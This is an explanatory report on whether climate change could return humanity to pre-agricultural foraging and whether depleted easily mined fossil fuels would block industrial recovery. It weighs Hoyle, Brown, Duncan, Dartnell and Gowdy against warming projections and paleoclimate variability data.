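# Could climate change return humanity to life before farming, and would spent fossil fuels block recovery?

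## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A small literature on how civilisations might end asks whether climate change could return humanity to life before farming. A few writers think it could. The ecological economist John Gowdy argues that farming depends on the unusually steady climate of the Holocene, the warm period of the last 11,700 years, and that warming will end both that steadiness and farming. The survivors would live by hunting, fishing and gathering, as everyone did until roughly 12,000 years ago. Other writers ask whether humanity could rebuild industry after a collapse from any cause. They make the one-time endowment argument, that easily reached fossil fuel could start industry only once. The first industrial countries burned coal that lay near the surface, and these writers say too little of it remains for anyone to do the same again.

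The claim that warming could make civilisation collapse and the claim that a lack of coal would prevent its recovery concern different losses. Evidence for one does little to support the other, although the two are often made together and can sound like a single story.

### Losing industry and losing farming

A society can lose industry and still farm. In 1700 the world had no steam-powered factories, but it had cities, universities, printed books and ocean shipping. Losing farming would set a society back much further, because towns depend on grain that other people grow and store.

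A lack of coal would matter for industry but hardly at all for farming. People farmed for about ten thousand years before anyone ran an engine on coal, and they could still grow wheat and rice if every seam were empty. So even if the endowment argument is entirely right, it implies a lasting world of farmers, perhaps much like that of 1700. For people to remain foragers permanently, something would have to stop crops from growing or stop people from growing them.

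How long either loss lasts also matters. A collapse that people reversed within three hundred years would be a horror, but it would not determine what the rest of human history looks like.

In this report, collapse means a large, lasting loss of population, states, trade and technical ability across most of the world. Researchers who study global catastrophes often use a lower threshold: the death of a quarter of the world's people within years or decades, along with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. That would kill over two billion people and leave about as many as were alive in 1999. No one has ever seen a worldwide collapse. The collapses that historians study, such as that of the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia some 4,200 years ago or of the Classic Maya cities, each affected one region while people elsewhere went on farming.

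Reversion is a farming society's return to foraging. A society can collapse without reverting, because it can lose its rulers, roads and most of its people and still keep farming. Recovery means regaining farming, then industry, after a collapse. Where farming never stopped, only industry has to be regained. The pre-agricultural level is a world population in the millions that lives by hunting, fishing and gathering.

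### How many people each way of life has fed

Gowdy takes his estimate of the world population before farming, 4 to 6 million people, from the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben. Other estimates for about the same date run up to 10 million. The later figures are firmer, and the growth rates below are simple averages calculated from the populations.

| When | World population | How most people got their food | Average growth since the row above |
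|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming, about 12,000 years ago | 4–6 million | Foraging | |
| 2,000 years ago | Over 200 million | Farming with human and animal muscle | About 0.04% a year |
| Around 1800 | About 1 billion | Farming with human and animal muscle | About 0.09% a year |
| Now | Over 8 billion | Farming, much of it with engines and factory-made fertiliser | About 0.9% a year |

A fall to 5 million people would leave one person for every 1,600 alive today. A fall to the population of 1800 would kill seven people in eight, and a fall to that of 2,000 years ago would kill 39 in 40. Either would be the worst disaster in human history, but would still leave more people than foraging has ever fed. A forecast of billions of deaths is therefore not necessarily a forecast of a return to life before farming, although writers sometimes treat the two as the same.

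The growth rates also give a rough idea of how long the population might take to recover. Five million people who could still farm would number a billion in about six centuries if they multiplied as fast as humanity has since 1800. At the rate of the eighteen centuries before 1800, they would need about six thousand years.

Carrying capacity is the number of people the Earth can feed over the long run with a given climate and technology. Ecologists have a standard equation for it, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838:

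dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the population, r is its growth rate when food is plentiful, and K is the carrying capacity. While N is well below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly its full rate. As N nears K, growth slows towards zero. If N is above K, the bracket is negative and the population shrinks.

The equation is crude, and many ecologists doubt that it describes wild populations well, but it distinguishes between two kinds of disaster that could kill the same number of people. A plague or a war cuts N but may leave K about the same, in which case the population grows back. A ruined climate cuts K, so the population stays low however long one waits. Gowdy thinks that a warmer, less steady climate removes the part of K that farming added.

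Human carrying capacity (K) differs from that of deer or sheep because people keep changing it. Farming raised it from millions to hundreds of millions. The Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, raised it again, and without it modern farming could not feed 8 billion. Some recent estimates put the long-run figure as low as two to four billion, depending partly on how well the researchers expect countries to cooperate. If those estimates are right, humanity is already feeding itself partly by using up soil, water and fuel that will not be replaced soon. K can fall because the climate worsens or because people lose a technique, and a collapse could easily bring both at once. The endowment argument is about technique. Its defenders think that K could not rise above its farming-age level a second time, because the fuel that made the first rise possible is gone.

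### Energy as savings and as income

Coal stores energy that plants captured from sunlight, mostly hundreds of millions of years ago. Mud and sediment buried the plants before they could rot, and heat and pressure turned them into coal. Oil and gas formed in a similar way, largely from plankton. All three form too slowly to be replaced on a timescale that matters to people, so economists call them a stock, meaning a fixed amount that users draw down. Wood, wind and falling water are flows. They arrive each year in amounts that depend on sunshine and rain, and nobody can use next year's supply now. Food and fodder are flows too, so the muscle power of people and oxen is also a flow.

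Forests are partly a stock and partly a flow. The standing timber in an old wood took a century or more to build up, and people can use it once. After that, they have only what the trees add each year.

An energy flow such as wood takes up far more land than a stock such as coal. Wood has a low power density, meaning that each unit of land yields little energy per year. Suppose a managed wood grows four tonnes of air-dried timber per hectare each year. A tonne of coal gives nearly twice the heat of a tonne of this timber, so a mine that produces 10,000 tonnes of coal a year supplies about as much heat as 20,000 tonnes of wood. Growing that much wood each year takes some 5,000 hectares, or 50 square kilometres, that cannot also grow wheat. The mine needs only a few hectares at the surface for as long as the seam lasts. People who rely on flows must therefore divide their land between fuel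 and food, a constraint that a stock of coal removes.

Easily accessible fuel is coal, oil or gas that people can extract with hand tools, animals or simple machines. It is the only kind that would help survivors starting over, but published totals usually measure something else. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2022), a long report on how far warming threatens the distant future, gives 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon as the range of estimates for recoverable fossil fuel, compared with the 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes that some studies assume, mostly as coal. Even Halstead's lower range assumes modern machinery, and he thinks burning all of it would require better coal-mining technology than anyone now plans. A world could therefore have a great deal of recoverable coal but very little that people could reach with hand tools.

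The worst case for farming and the worst case for fuel tend to occur together. Halstead estimates that burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would most likely bring 7 °C of warming, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5 °C. It would also leave no recoverable coal for survivors. If people stop burning fuel early, warming stays lower and more coal stays in the ground. The link is loose because miners take the shallow seams first, so a civilisation could use up the coal that survivors would need long before it had burned enough to endanger the harvest.

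### How much warming current policies imply

Warming here means the rise in global average surface temperature above its pre-industrial level. It had reached about 1.3 °C in 2024, according to *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' climate policies. The group projects 2.7 °C by 2100 if governments keep their current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. It projects 1.9 °C if they also meet every target they have announced, including long-term promises of net zero emissions.

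The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly estimate of warming, the Emissions Gap Report, and the 2026 edition came out in October. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to it, summarised its finding as warming that stays below 2.8 °C by 2100 on current policies and below 2.1 °C if countries keep all their pledges. *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal 'in the next few years'* (Borenstein 2026), an Associated Press story from September, covers another UN report, which projects 2.6 °C on current policies. *UN report warns world has entered 'uncharted territory'*, in Down To Earth, describes a third, from December 2025, which gives a wider range of 2.4 to 3.9 °C later this century, based on countries' pledges, which are usually more ambitious than their policies. The central estimates agree well, but the upper ends differ, and those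 matter most for the survival of farming.

These projections have changed little in five years. Climate Action Tracker's current-policy figure was 2.7 °C from 2021 to 2024, 2.6 °C in 2025 and 2.7 °C again in 2026 (Beament, *World goes over climate cliff*, 2026). The group attributes the latest rise mostly to updated data. UNEP's figure fell from 3.1 °C in 2024 to 2.8 °C in the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), but a third of that fall came from a change of method.

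Before that, the outlook had improved a great deal. Halstead writes that current policy once seemed likely to bring 4 °C of warming, with more than a 10% chance of 6 °C. In 2022, he put the most likely level at about 2.7 °C, the chance of 4 °C at around 5% and the chance of 6 °C well below 1%. He explains that cheaper clean technology and stronger policy had lowered expected emissions, and that scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Much of the gloomiest writing about farming and collapse dates from the years when 4 °C looked like the default, which is a reason to discount it somewhat.

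They should not discount it entirely. Halstead also expected policy to keep strengthening, but it mostly has not. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has stalled for five years and that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back their climate action. A one-in-twenty chance of 4 °C is also not small, given what might come with it.

In Climate Action Tracker's current-policy case, temperatures are still rising in 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of UNEP's executive summary, gives the rule of thumb that every five years of emissions at today's level adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming. Unless people remove the carbon dioxide from the air, Halstead notes, its concentration will return to natural levels only after hundreds of thousands of years. Carrying capacity is a long-run quantity, so it depends as much on the temperature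 in 2300 as on the temperature in 2100.

### What a lasting pre-agricultural world would require

Warming would not have to do all the killing. Halstead's own worry about recovery is that a pandemic or a nuclear war might bring society down and leave the survivors to rebuild in a less hospitable climate. Whatever starts the fall, though, humanity would end up at the pre-agricultural level and stay there only if all of these things were true:

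- Farming fails nearly everywhere, including in the cold regions that warming makes more suitable for crops. Five million is roughly the population of New Zealand, so one surviving farm region of that size would already match the whole foraging world.
- Warming runs well past the 2.7 or 2.8 °C that current policies imply, or a smaller rise sets off some abrupt change, such as the failure of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards, or harvests prove much more fragile than they have been so far.
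- Farmers cannot adapt by moving, watering their fields, switching to hardier crops or living off herds. Herders are not foragers, so they would have to fail as well.
- The survivors lose their seeds, their animals and their knowledge of how to use them, or the climate makes all three useless.
- The bad conditions last for many thousands of years without a long enough break. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the start of the Holocene, and their descendants could do it again.
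- Enough wild plants, fish and game survive the same climate to feed a few million people. If they do not, the outcome is extinction.

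## The argument that fossil fuel can start an industrial society only once

None of those conditions involves coal, but the writers who first argued that a fallen civilisation would not recover gave the loss of coal, oil and rich ores as their reason. The best known was the British astronomer Fred Hoyle, whose lectures at the University of Washington were published in 1964 as *Of Men and Galaxies*. Hoyle rejected what he said was a common assumption, that another species would take over if humanity failed. With the coal, the oil and the best metal ores gone, he said, no species could make "the long climb from primitive conditions to high-level technology". He called it "a one-shot affair" and thought the same must be true on every other planet.

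Hoyle cared about this because he wanted to know how many intelligent species the galaxy might hold. About ten years later, in *The Emergence of Intelligence in the Universe*, he estimated that very few would exist at any one time unless each lasted more than 10,000 years. He doubted that humanity would last that long, though by then he blamed aggression and overcrowding more than a lack of fuel.

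The 1964 passage is only a paragraph long. The American geochemist Harrison Brown (1954) had worked out the argument much more fully a decade earlier, in *The Challenge of Man's Future*. Early metalworkers and miners picked up copper crystals and lumps of coal from the ground, and the first oilmen needed only shallow wells. By the 1950s, miners were following seams deeper and drillers were going down thousands of feet. Only a highly mechanised society can do that, and Brown thought no such society could have developed without the rich deposits it had since used up. He wrote that if machine civilisation ever stopped, it would "probably never again come into existence".

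Brown knew of no physical law that would stop people from moving to water, atomic and solar power while their machines still worked, so he did not think that running out of fossil fuel would itself end industry. He feared that a catastrophe, above all a war, would stop the machines before people made the switch.

### The Olduvai theory

Richard Duncan, an American electrical engineer, heard Hoyle's lectures and spent much of the next three decades turning the idea into a forecast with specific dates. *The Olduvai Theory* (Duncan 1996) takes its name from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, where archaeologists have found some of the oldest stone tools. Duncan meant the name as a metaphor for a coming return to the Stone Age.

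He measured industrial civilisation by world energy use divided by world population. He dated its start to the year this ratio first reached 37% of its peak, and its end to the year the ratio would fall back to that level. By this definition it would last less than a century, from 1930 to about 2025. In four sets of data, the ratio peaked around 1977 at roughly 11.5 barrels of oil equivalent per person per year, then fell by an average of 0.9% a year.

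In a later paper with the same title, *The Olduvai Theory*, Duncan (2005) replaced the earlier decline with a plateau. He predicted that the steep fall would begin around 2008, as power grids failed permanently, one region at a time, and that industrial civilisation would end around 2030. World population would peak at 6.9 billion in 2015 and drop to 2 billion by 2050. But energy use per person rose by 9.7% between 2000 and 2007. In *The Olduvai Theory*, Duncan (2009) attributed the rise to a few developing countries, chiefly China, India and Brazil, and kept 2030 as the end date.

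To his credit, Duncan told readers they could prove him wrong by collecting more data. The 2026 edition of the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts world energy supply at 600 exajoules in 2025, up from 524 in 2015. Counting only the five sources Duncan counted (oil, gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric power), that is equivalent to about 12 barrels of oil for each of 8.2 billion people, slightly above what he said was the all-time peak. Had his 0.9% annual decline continued, the figure would be about 7.4. For industrial civilisation to end on his schedule, energy use per person would now have to fall by around 70% in four years. His forecasts for energy use per person and population have both failed.

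That failure only slightly weakens the endowment argument, because Duncan was forecasting when industrial society would fall, whereas Hoyle and Brown asked whether anyone could build another one afterwards. Duncan's 1996 sketch of the future shows several later attempts at industry, all of which fail, but he had no data on whether they would.

Duncan also claimed as a forerunner the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, best known for predicting the peak of American oil production. Hubbert wrote in *Science* in 1949 that the release of energy from fossil fuels "can only happen once". In the same passage, which Duncan's 2009 paper quotes, Hubbert said that people could in principle keep their energy use high indefinitely by relying on sunlight. So the fact that fossil fuels can be burned only once does not show that a second industrial society would need them.

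### The argument in steps

The endowment argument has five premises:

1. An industrial society needs a great deal of concentrated heat, to make iron, cement, glass and brick and to drive engines.
2. The first industrial societies got that heat from shallow coal, which people could dig with simple tools.
3. Miners have since taken that coal.
4. The fuel that remains is out of reach without powerful machines, and people could build those machines only because they had coal.
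5. No other source of heat would do for people who have no industry yet.

If all five premises are true, a society that loses its industry cannot get it back. Brown spelled out most of the argument. Writers tend to leave the last premise unstated, although the others prove very little without it. Britain's use of coal shows that coal was enough to start an industrial revolution, but most of the serious disagreement is about whether it was necessary.

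### Running an industrial society and reaching one

The fullest modern treatment is Lewis Dartnell's 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon, *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* Dartnell, a British astrobiologist who had written a popular guide to rebuilding civilisation, supposed that survivors had no coal or oil and asked how far they could rebuild.

He distinguishes running an industrial society without fossil fuel from starting one. A country that already has factories might run them on wind, water and sunlight because it can make the turbines and panels, but survivors would first have to develop that ability. So if a modern country gave up fossil fuel tomorrow, that would not show that anyone could have industrialised without it.

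Solar panels are his clearest example. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, he explained that a panel needs silicon about as pure as that in a computer chip. A society able to purify it must already have plenty of energy, which he called a chicken-and-egg problem.

The steam engine raises a similar difficulty. The essay in Subrealism's blog post *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) asks whether anyone would have had the chance to try out wasteful early engines without easily mined coal. The first practical ones, from 1712, turned less than 1% of the coal's heat into useful work, and they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where the fuel was almost free. Dartnell also wonders whether engineers could have built the internal combustion engine, whose parts must fit together precisely, without first practising on something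 cruder.

Electricity would solve part of the problem for survivors. A passage in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015) describes a society that connects generators to simple windmills and waterwheels, moves on to turbines and dams, and travels by electric train and tram. Such a society would have trouble producing high temperatures. Mirrors can focus sunlight well enough to boil water and drive a generator, but it is hard to reach blast-furnace temperatures with them, and they need a sunny climate. Dartnell saw "few good options but to burn stuff" for the highest temperatures.

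The fuel does not have to be fossil, however. Ironworks used charcoal before coal, and some in Brazil still do. The philosopher William MacAskill, who recommended the essay in 2022, understood it to conclude that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult. That is much weaker than Hoyle's claim that it would be impossible.

In the best-known recent version of the argument, Dartnell assumes as a thought experiment that survivors would have no coal. He told 80,000 Hours that plenty of coal remains that people could dig from open pits, and that only oil would be hard to reach. He left coal out to see what would happen if the collapse came a century or two from now, or if the survivors lived nowhere near a pit.

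### Whether wood, wind and water could have replaced coal

In 2012, commenters on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and existential risk, argued about whether anything could have replaced coal. One had said that a civilisation reduced to Roman technology would run short of ore. A pseudonymous commenter, taw, called this "essentially 100% wrong and backwards".

taw has a much stronger case on metal. Burning destroys coal, but the iron in a bridge remains after the bridge collapses. Even badly rusted steel is a rich ore, as Dartnell also says. taw put world steel production at 1.49 billion tonnes a year. One year's output would provide about seven tonnes per person in a world of 200 million, roughly the population in Roman times. Hoyle and Brown both argued that the loss of ores would hinder any second attempt at industrialization, but that part of their argument looks weak.

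taw's case on energy started from history. Wood, muscle, wind and water powered every society before coal, and carried some of them a long way. Most American locomotives burned wood until 1870, and whole industries ran on water power for decades. In taw's view, that people used coal shows only that they were not foolish enough to leave it in the ground.

taw also calculated that the world's 1990 wood harvest of 3.5 billion cubic metres held about 47 trillion megajoules, against 20 trillion in all the coal mined in 1905. This assumed unusually heavy wood, at 0.9 tonnes per cubic metre. At a more typical 0.6 tonnes, the harvest held about 31 trillion megajoules, still about 50% more than the coal. If managed woodland yields four tonnes per hectare each year, replacing the coal of 1905 would take some 330 million hectares, or about a twelfth of today's forest.

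The replies mostly accepted that there is enough renewable energy in total, but said this was the wrong measure. Wood is bulky, grows over wide areas, and is often far from the people who want to burn it. A British ironmaster in 1800 could not use pine from the Rocky Mountains. One commenter noted that England never ran out of wood, but the price rose until some uses were no longer profitable, and coal then took over. taw answered that ships could have brought wood from Scandinavia or America. The commenter replied that shipping by sail cost too much, and that if coal was not worth shipping across the Atlantic, charcoal, which holds about as much energy, would not have been either.

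taw's other suggestion was to move the factories to the forests. This runs into the low power density of wood. A ten-mile square of managed woodland, at the same four tonnes per hectare, gives only about as much heat each year as one modest colliery.

Haulage makes things worse as a works grows. Suppose a furnace stands in the middle of a circular wood that supplies all its fuel. If it burns *W* tonnes of wood a year and each square kilometre yields *y* tonnes, the radius of the wood is

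r = √(W / πy)

and the average load travels two-thirds of *r*. A furnace that burns 20,000 tonnes a year needs a wood four kilometres in radius and an average haul of 2.7 kilometres. One that burns 100 times as much needs a radius of 40 kilometres and an average haul of 27. It has to move 100 times the weight ten times as far, which is 1,000 times the cartage. Rivers that can float timber help a great deal, but only where they happen to run.

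So taw seems right about the total, and the critics seem right about large works. A society without coal could have many small furnaces, each beside its own woodland, but would struggle to run a steel town. Nobody in the exchange worked out whether small furnaces could make enough metal for dams, cables and generators, which would then replace some of the wood as a source of energy. My guess is that they could, but slowly.

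A collapse would ease the shortage of land. Dartnell expects forest to grow back over abandoned fields within a decade or two, so the first generations of survivors would have more wood than they needed. Land would become scarce again as the population grew, much as it did in Elizabethan England, when fuel prices rose around the towns. But at the pace of population growth before 1800, that could take many centuries.

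### Why a lack of coal cannot end farming

Even if all five premises are true, a lack of coal could at most hold people at a pre-industrial level. Duncan's own timeline puts the start of farming nearly ten thousand years before James Watt's steam engine.

Most of the writers who make the argument accept this, even when their titles suggest otherwise. Duncan's 1996 paper is subtitled "Sliding Towards a Post-Industrial Stone Age", but it describes people living in farming villages. The exception is *Energy and Human Evolution*, an essay from the 1990s, which claims that the human species is unlikely to last long without fossil energy.

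| Writer or work | What ends industry | How the survivors live |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1949 | Cultural decline | As farmers, in numbers that farming can support |
| Brown, 1954 | War or another catastrophe | As farmers, eventually about 5 billion of them |
| Hoyle, 1964 | Any failure of the species | He does not say |
| Duncan, 1996 | Falling energy use per person | In farming villages, kinship tribes and rogue bands |
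| Duncan, 2005 | Permanent blackouts | Close to the "agrarian level", 2 billion people by 2050 |
| *Energy and Human Evolution* | Exhaustion of fossil fuels | Probably not for long |

The extinction claim is implausible, since people lived without fossil fuel for some 300,000 years. Brown's figure of 5 billion people looks too high for farming without machines or factory-made fertiliser, since the world's population in 1800 was about a billion.

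Suddenly losing fuel would still be a catastrophe for modern farming, which depends on tractors, pumps and factory-made fertiliser. Brown expected the population to fall well below what hand farming could feed, because starving people fight over food and disease spreads. People might also eat their seed grain and breeding animals. Phosphorus is another worry, and taw conceded that scrap would not supply it. In some regions, farming could stop altogether.

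For that to happen everywhere, though, every farming region would have to lose its seed, animals and skills at about the same time. Brown thought that the societies least dependent on machines had the best chance of surviving, and many millions of smallholders, who could supply their neighbours with seed, still farm mostly by hand. Fossil fuel could do lasting harm to farming everywhere only through the warming caused by burning it, not through running out of it.

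A world without coal would not have to look like 1700. Brown pictured a world much like that, with high death rates, hardly any metal and therefore very little electricity. Dartnell is more hopeful because survivors who knew about germs could grind lenses and build microscopes, and those who understood magnets and copper wire could fit a generator to a windmill. One LessWrong commenter doubted that such knowledge would last, pointing to how much Europe forgot between AD 100 and AD 700. taw replied that this loss happened mainly at the western edge of the Roman Empire.

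### What evidence would settle each premise

All five premises are empirical, although the first depends partly on what counts as industry. A waterwheel can drive a textile mill but cannot supply the heat to smelt iron. Chemistry fixes the temperatures needed to make iron, cement and glass, but how much of each a society needs before it can start making better machines is an open engineering question.

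The claim that early industry ran on shallow coal can be checked against mining records, and hardly anyone disputes it for Britain. To find out whether such coal is gone, geologists would need to record how deep and thick each remaining seam is and who lives near it, because a national total in tonnes does not help much.

One LessWrong commenter says that some miners were draining pits well below sea level by the 1620s, almost a century before the first practical steam engine. So the premise is too strong if it means that only steam could drain a mine. The argument then depends on how much coal people and horses could raise from such depths, and at what cost.

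Whether anything else could replace coal is the hardest part of the argument to test. Some regions industrialised with little coal, and some industries run on charcoal or falling water today, but all of them could buy machines or copy designs from places that had used coal. They show that an industrial society can run without coal, but Dartnell asked whether one could start without it. There is no clean historical case, because industry has begun from scratch only once.

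An experiment might do better. The Future Fund, a charitable fund that has since closed, wanted to pay for "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild key technologies with only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. Dartnell liked the idea but saw a problem of scale, since rebuilding a society takes tens of thousands of people and could take generations.

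## Evidence from ice cores and archaeology on when farming fails

*Our hunter-gatherer future* (Gowdy, 2020), an essay in the journal Futures, makes the fullest case that warming will end farming everywhere. Gowdy expects warming of 3 to 4 °C by 2100 and eventually 8 °C or more, a state he calls the mega-greenhouse. He thinks this would bring back the erratic weather of the Pleistocene, when nobody farmed.

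Gowdy predicts that large-scale grain farming will end within 100 to 200 years, mainly because of the climate. He also expects cheap fossil energy to run out, water to become scarce and soils to deteriorate, leaving farmers with fewer ways to cope with unstable weather. He thinks moving the grain belt north would not help much, because the soils of northern Canada and Russia are poor and temperatures vary more towards the poles. He expects the population to fall as harvests shrink, and states that depend on a grain surplus to lose control over people. He sees a strong case for a sudden crash but accepts that a slow enough decline might end in a "soft landing".

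Would farming start again once the survivors were living in scattered bands? "Probably not", he writes, for three reasons:

1. Temperatures would be too unstable for the major grain crops.
2. Today's varieties of wheat, rice and maize cannot survive without people to tend them, so they would have died out.
3. Foragers in the Pleistocene did not choose farming, and foragers in the future would be unlikely to choose it either.

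Gowdy does not think this would be the worst outcome. He argues that early farmers were shorter and sicker than foragers, and that most people in early states lived more or less as slaves. He wants governments to prepare by returning land to the wild, reducing the population and protecting the few peoples who still know how to live off wild food.

His dated prediction covers only large-scale grain farming, but his conclusion doubts that any farming will be possible, and he doesn't distinguish the two claims. People can also live on potatoes, cassava, garden vegetables and goats, and a world that had lost its wheat belts could still feed many times more people with these than foraging ever did. So his prediction of 100 to 200 years could be right without humanity returning to hunting and gathering. He also treated the high-emissions path as the most realistic, but current policies now imply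 2.7 or 2.8 °C of warming, slightly below the bottom of his range.

### Why nobody farmed in the ice age

Gowdy takes his main premise from Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger's *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001). People with good tools and a close knowledge of plants lived through tens of thousands of years of the last ice age without farming. The climate settled about 11,600 years ago, and over the following millennia people in several parts of the world separately began to grow crops. The researchers proposed that farming had been impossible in the ice age because the climate was dry, low in carbon dioxide and always changing, and that it was, in the long run, compulsory afterwards.

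Much of the evidence for past climate change came from Greenland, where snow has built up into ice layer by layer. The share of a heavy form of oxygen in each layer roughly indicates the temperature when the snow fell, and calcium indicates the amount of windblown dust, which is higher when the land is dry. Ice cores show abrupt warmings and coolings, with spikes that lasted only a decade or two. Seabed mud off California shows a similar pattern. The water temperature there varied by about 8 °C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2 °C in the Holocene.

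Richerson and colleagues roughly estimated what this would have meant for farmers. Countries now lose about 10% of their crops to bad weather, and individual Mexican states lose between 10 and 40%. If the swings at lower latitudes had grown as much as those in Greenland, floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade, and farmers would have had crippling losses in most years. Stored grain can feed a village through a winter, but it is little help in a run of bad years. Foragers cope better because they can switch foods. Native Californians who lived on acorns, for example, gathered them from several kinds of oak and turned to the less popular kinds when the best failed.

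Slower climate swings would also have been a problem. Most plant foods are low in protein and many are toxic, so people need a long time to work out a healthy diet based on them. They also have to reorganise their work and society around the harvest. The researchers doubted that anyone could have made these changes before the climate changed again.

Low carbon dioxide also made farming harder during the ice ages. Plants build their tissue from carbon dioxide, and ice-age air held only about 190 parts per million, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Plants had to take in more air to get enough, so they lost more water in a world that was already dry. *Uncooling the planet* (2025) concludes that wild cereals were growing near the lower limit of what they could tolerate, so cultivation offered little that foraging did not. *Seed size effects on plant establishment under low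 atmospheric CO2* suggests that scarce carbon dioxide favoured plants with large seeds, which early farmers wanted, so the ice ages may have helped to produce good crops even though they made those crops very hard to grow.

Richerson and colleagues could not say which feature of the ice-age climate mattered most, although they suspected the climate swings. Their best clue is the Younger Dryas, a return of ice-age conditions that lasted from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, but villagers in the Levant who had been living on wild grain went back to moving from place to place. So a bad climate could apparently drive people away from plant foods even without a fall in carbon dioxide. This is the best ice-age evidence for Gowdy's argument, but cold and drought returned along with the swings, and their effects are hard to separate.

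One rival explanation comes from the economist Andrea Matranga, who argues in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* that the seasons became more extreme as the ice age ended, so foragers in some regions had to settle down and store food for the lean months, and once settled, they took up farming. If he is right, a stable climate from year to year matters less.

The 2001 hypothesis is also mainly about why nobody invented farming. Continuing to farm is much easier for people who already have seed, ploughs and irrigation ditches. The estimate of crippling losses would apply to them as well, but it depends on the assumption that the climate varied as much in the farming latitudes as in Greenland.

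### Whether a hotter world would resemble an ice age

Low carbon dioxide will not return. Gowdy lists it among the things that held farming back, but he forecasts that the concentration could pass 1,400 parts per million by 2300, more than seven times the ice-age level. Worldwide dryness like that of the ice age is also unlikely, because more water evaporates from warmer seas and falls as rain, although some farming regions will dry out. When the paper proposing the hypothesis came out, UC Davis' *Cold Planet Stopped Agriculture From Developing* reported that the researchers thought global cooling was a bigger problem for human survival than warming.

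The analogy therefore depends on the temperature swings. Gowdy illustrates them with data from Greenland ice and projects the pattern of the last few thousand years of the Pleistocene into the future as "a rough guess".

Rehfeld, Münch and colleagues (2018) checked whether Greenland's temperature record is representative of the rest of the world in *Global patterns of declining temperature variability from Last Glacial Maximum to Holocene*. They collected 28 temperature records from seabed mud, ice and other sources that cover both the coldest part of the ice age and the last 8,000 years, and supported them with a larger set of records that cover only one of those periods. For temperature swings that take between 500 and 1,750 years, they compared the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, in the two periods. The square root of the ratio of the two variances shows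 how many times larger a typical swing was in one period than in the other.

| Region | Ice-age variance divided by Holocene variance | Size of a typical ice-age swing compared with the Holocene |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 73 | 8.5 times |
| Northern mid-latitudes (20–50° N) | 11 | 3.3 times |
| Southern mid-latitudes (20–50° S) | 5.4 | 2.3 times |
| Antarctica | 2.5 | 1.6 times |
| Tropics | 2.1 | 1.4 times |
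| World without Greenland | 4.4 | 2.1 times |

The ice-age climate was less steady than the Holocene in every region, but Greenland was an extreme outlier. Rehfeld and colleagues suspect that the height of the ice sheet, shifting sea ice, or changes in the season when snow fell may have exaggerated the variability in the record there. They say scientists need to rethink the contrast between an unstable ice age and a very stable Holocene.

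Gowdy also writes that the average global temperature sometimes changed by as much as 8 °C within two centuries. This is very unlikely to be right, since the world took thousands of years to warm by 3 to 8 °C between the ice age and the Holocene. Temperatures in Greenland did change that much and that quickly.

The hypothesis does not depend on Greenland, however. Swings three times as large in the northern mid-latitudes are still substantial, and much of the world's wheat and maize now grows there. The table also covers only slow swings, which affect whether people could have developed farming over many generations. A farmer cares more about whether next summer will be like this one. For that timescale, the only worldwide figure Rehfeld and colleagues had came from climate models, in which the ice-age variance was 1.28 times the Holocene's. That would make a typical swing only about 13%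 larger, although they think the models may understate the change. If the models are anywhere near right, it seems doubtful that an ice-age farmer would have lost most harvests.

The worst problem for Gowdy is that temperatures became steadier as the ice age ended, when the world warmed by 3 to 8 °C, the amount of warming he fears. Rehfeld and colleagues attribute this to the temperature contrast between the equator and the poles, which drives much of the weather and shrank because the poles warmed faster than the tropics. The researchers warn against extrapolating directly from the ice age to the future, but they expect the relationship to hold because the poles are again warming faster. If so, warming takes the climate further from Pleistocene conditions.

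The last interglacial, a warm spell that began about 130,000 years ago, is the closest thing to a past test of a climate warmer than the Holocene. According to Richerson and colleagues, some northern records suggest that its climate varied a great deal, while others show ten thousand years of stability. Nobody farmed then, but the researchers doubted that people of that time had the skills to do so.

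### Swings from one year to the next

Newer studies look at the short timescales that matter to farmers. Suarez-Gutierrez and Maher, in *Temperature variability projections remain uncertain* (2026), compared eleven climate models, each run many times from slightly different starting points to separate chance from trend. For each season in each of 33 land and ocean regions, they kept only the models that reproduced observed temperatures well. Even the remaining models differed on how much temperature variability would change and, over large areas, on whether it would rise or fall.

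The models broadly agree that winter temperatures in the northern middle and high latitudes will become steadier as snow and sea ice retreat. They also project more variable temperatures on tropical land and in European summers, partly because soils dry out. Under very strong warming, the projected swings on tropical land grow by about an eighth by the 2090s. Suarez-Gutierrez and Maher found that their selected models projected larger increases than the full set in parts of South America, Africa and Australia, so the usual averages may be too low there.

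The evidence on rainfall supports Gowdy better. According to *Future rainfall variability*, which describes work by Chinese scientists and Britain's Met Office, around two-thirds of the world's land will become wetter and have more variable rainfall. Over most of that land, variability will increase more than average rainfall. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) reported that rainfall has become more uneven since the 1900s, over periods from days to weeks. In *Hydroclimate volatility on a warming Earth*, Swain, Prein and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on sudden shifts between very dry and very wet conditions, which they call whiplash. They estimate that 3 °C of warming would more than double whiplash over land on a scale of months and increase it by about half from year to year.

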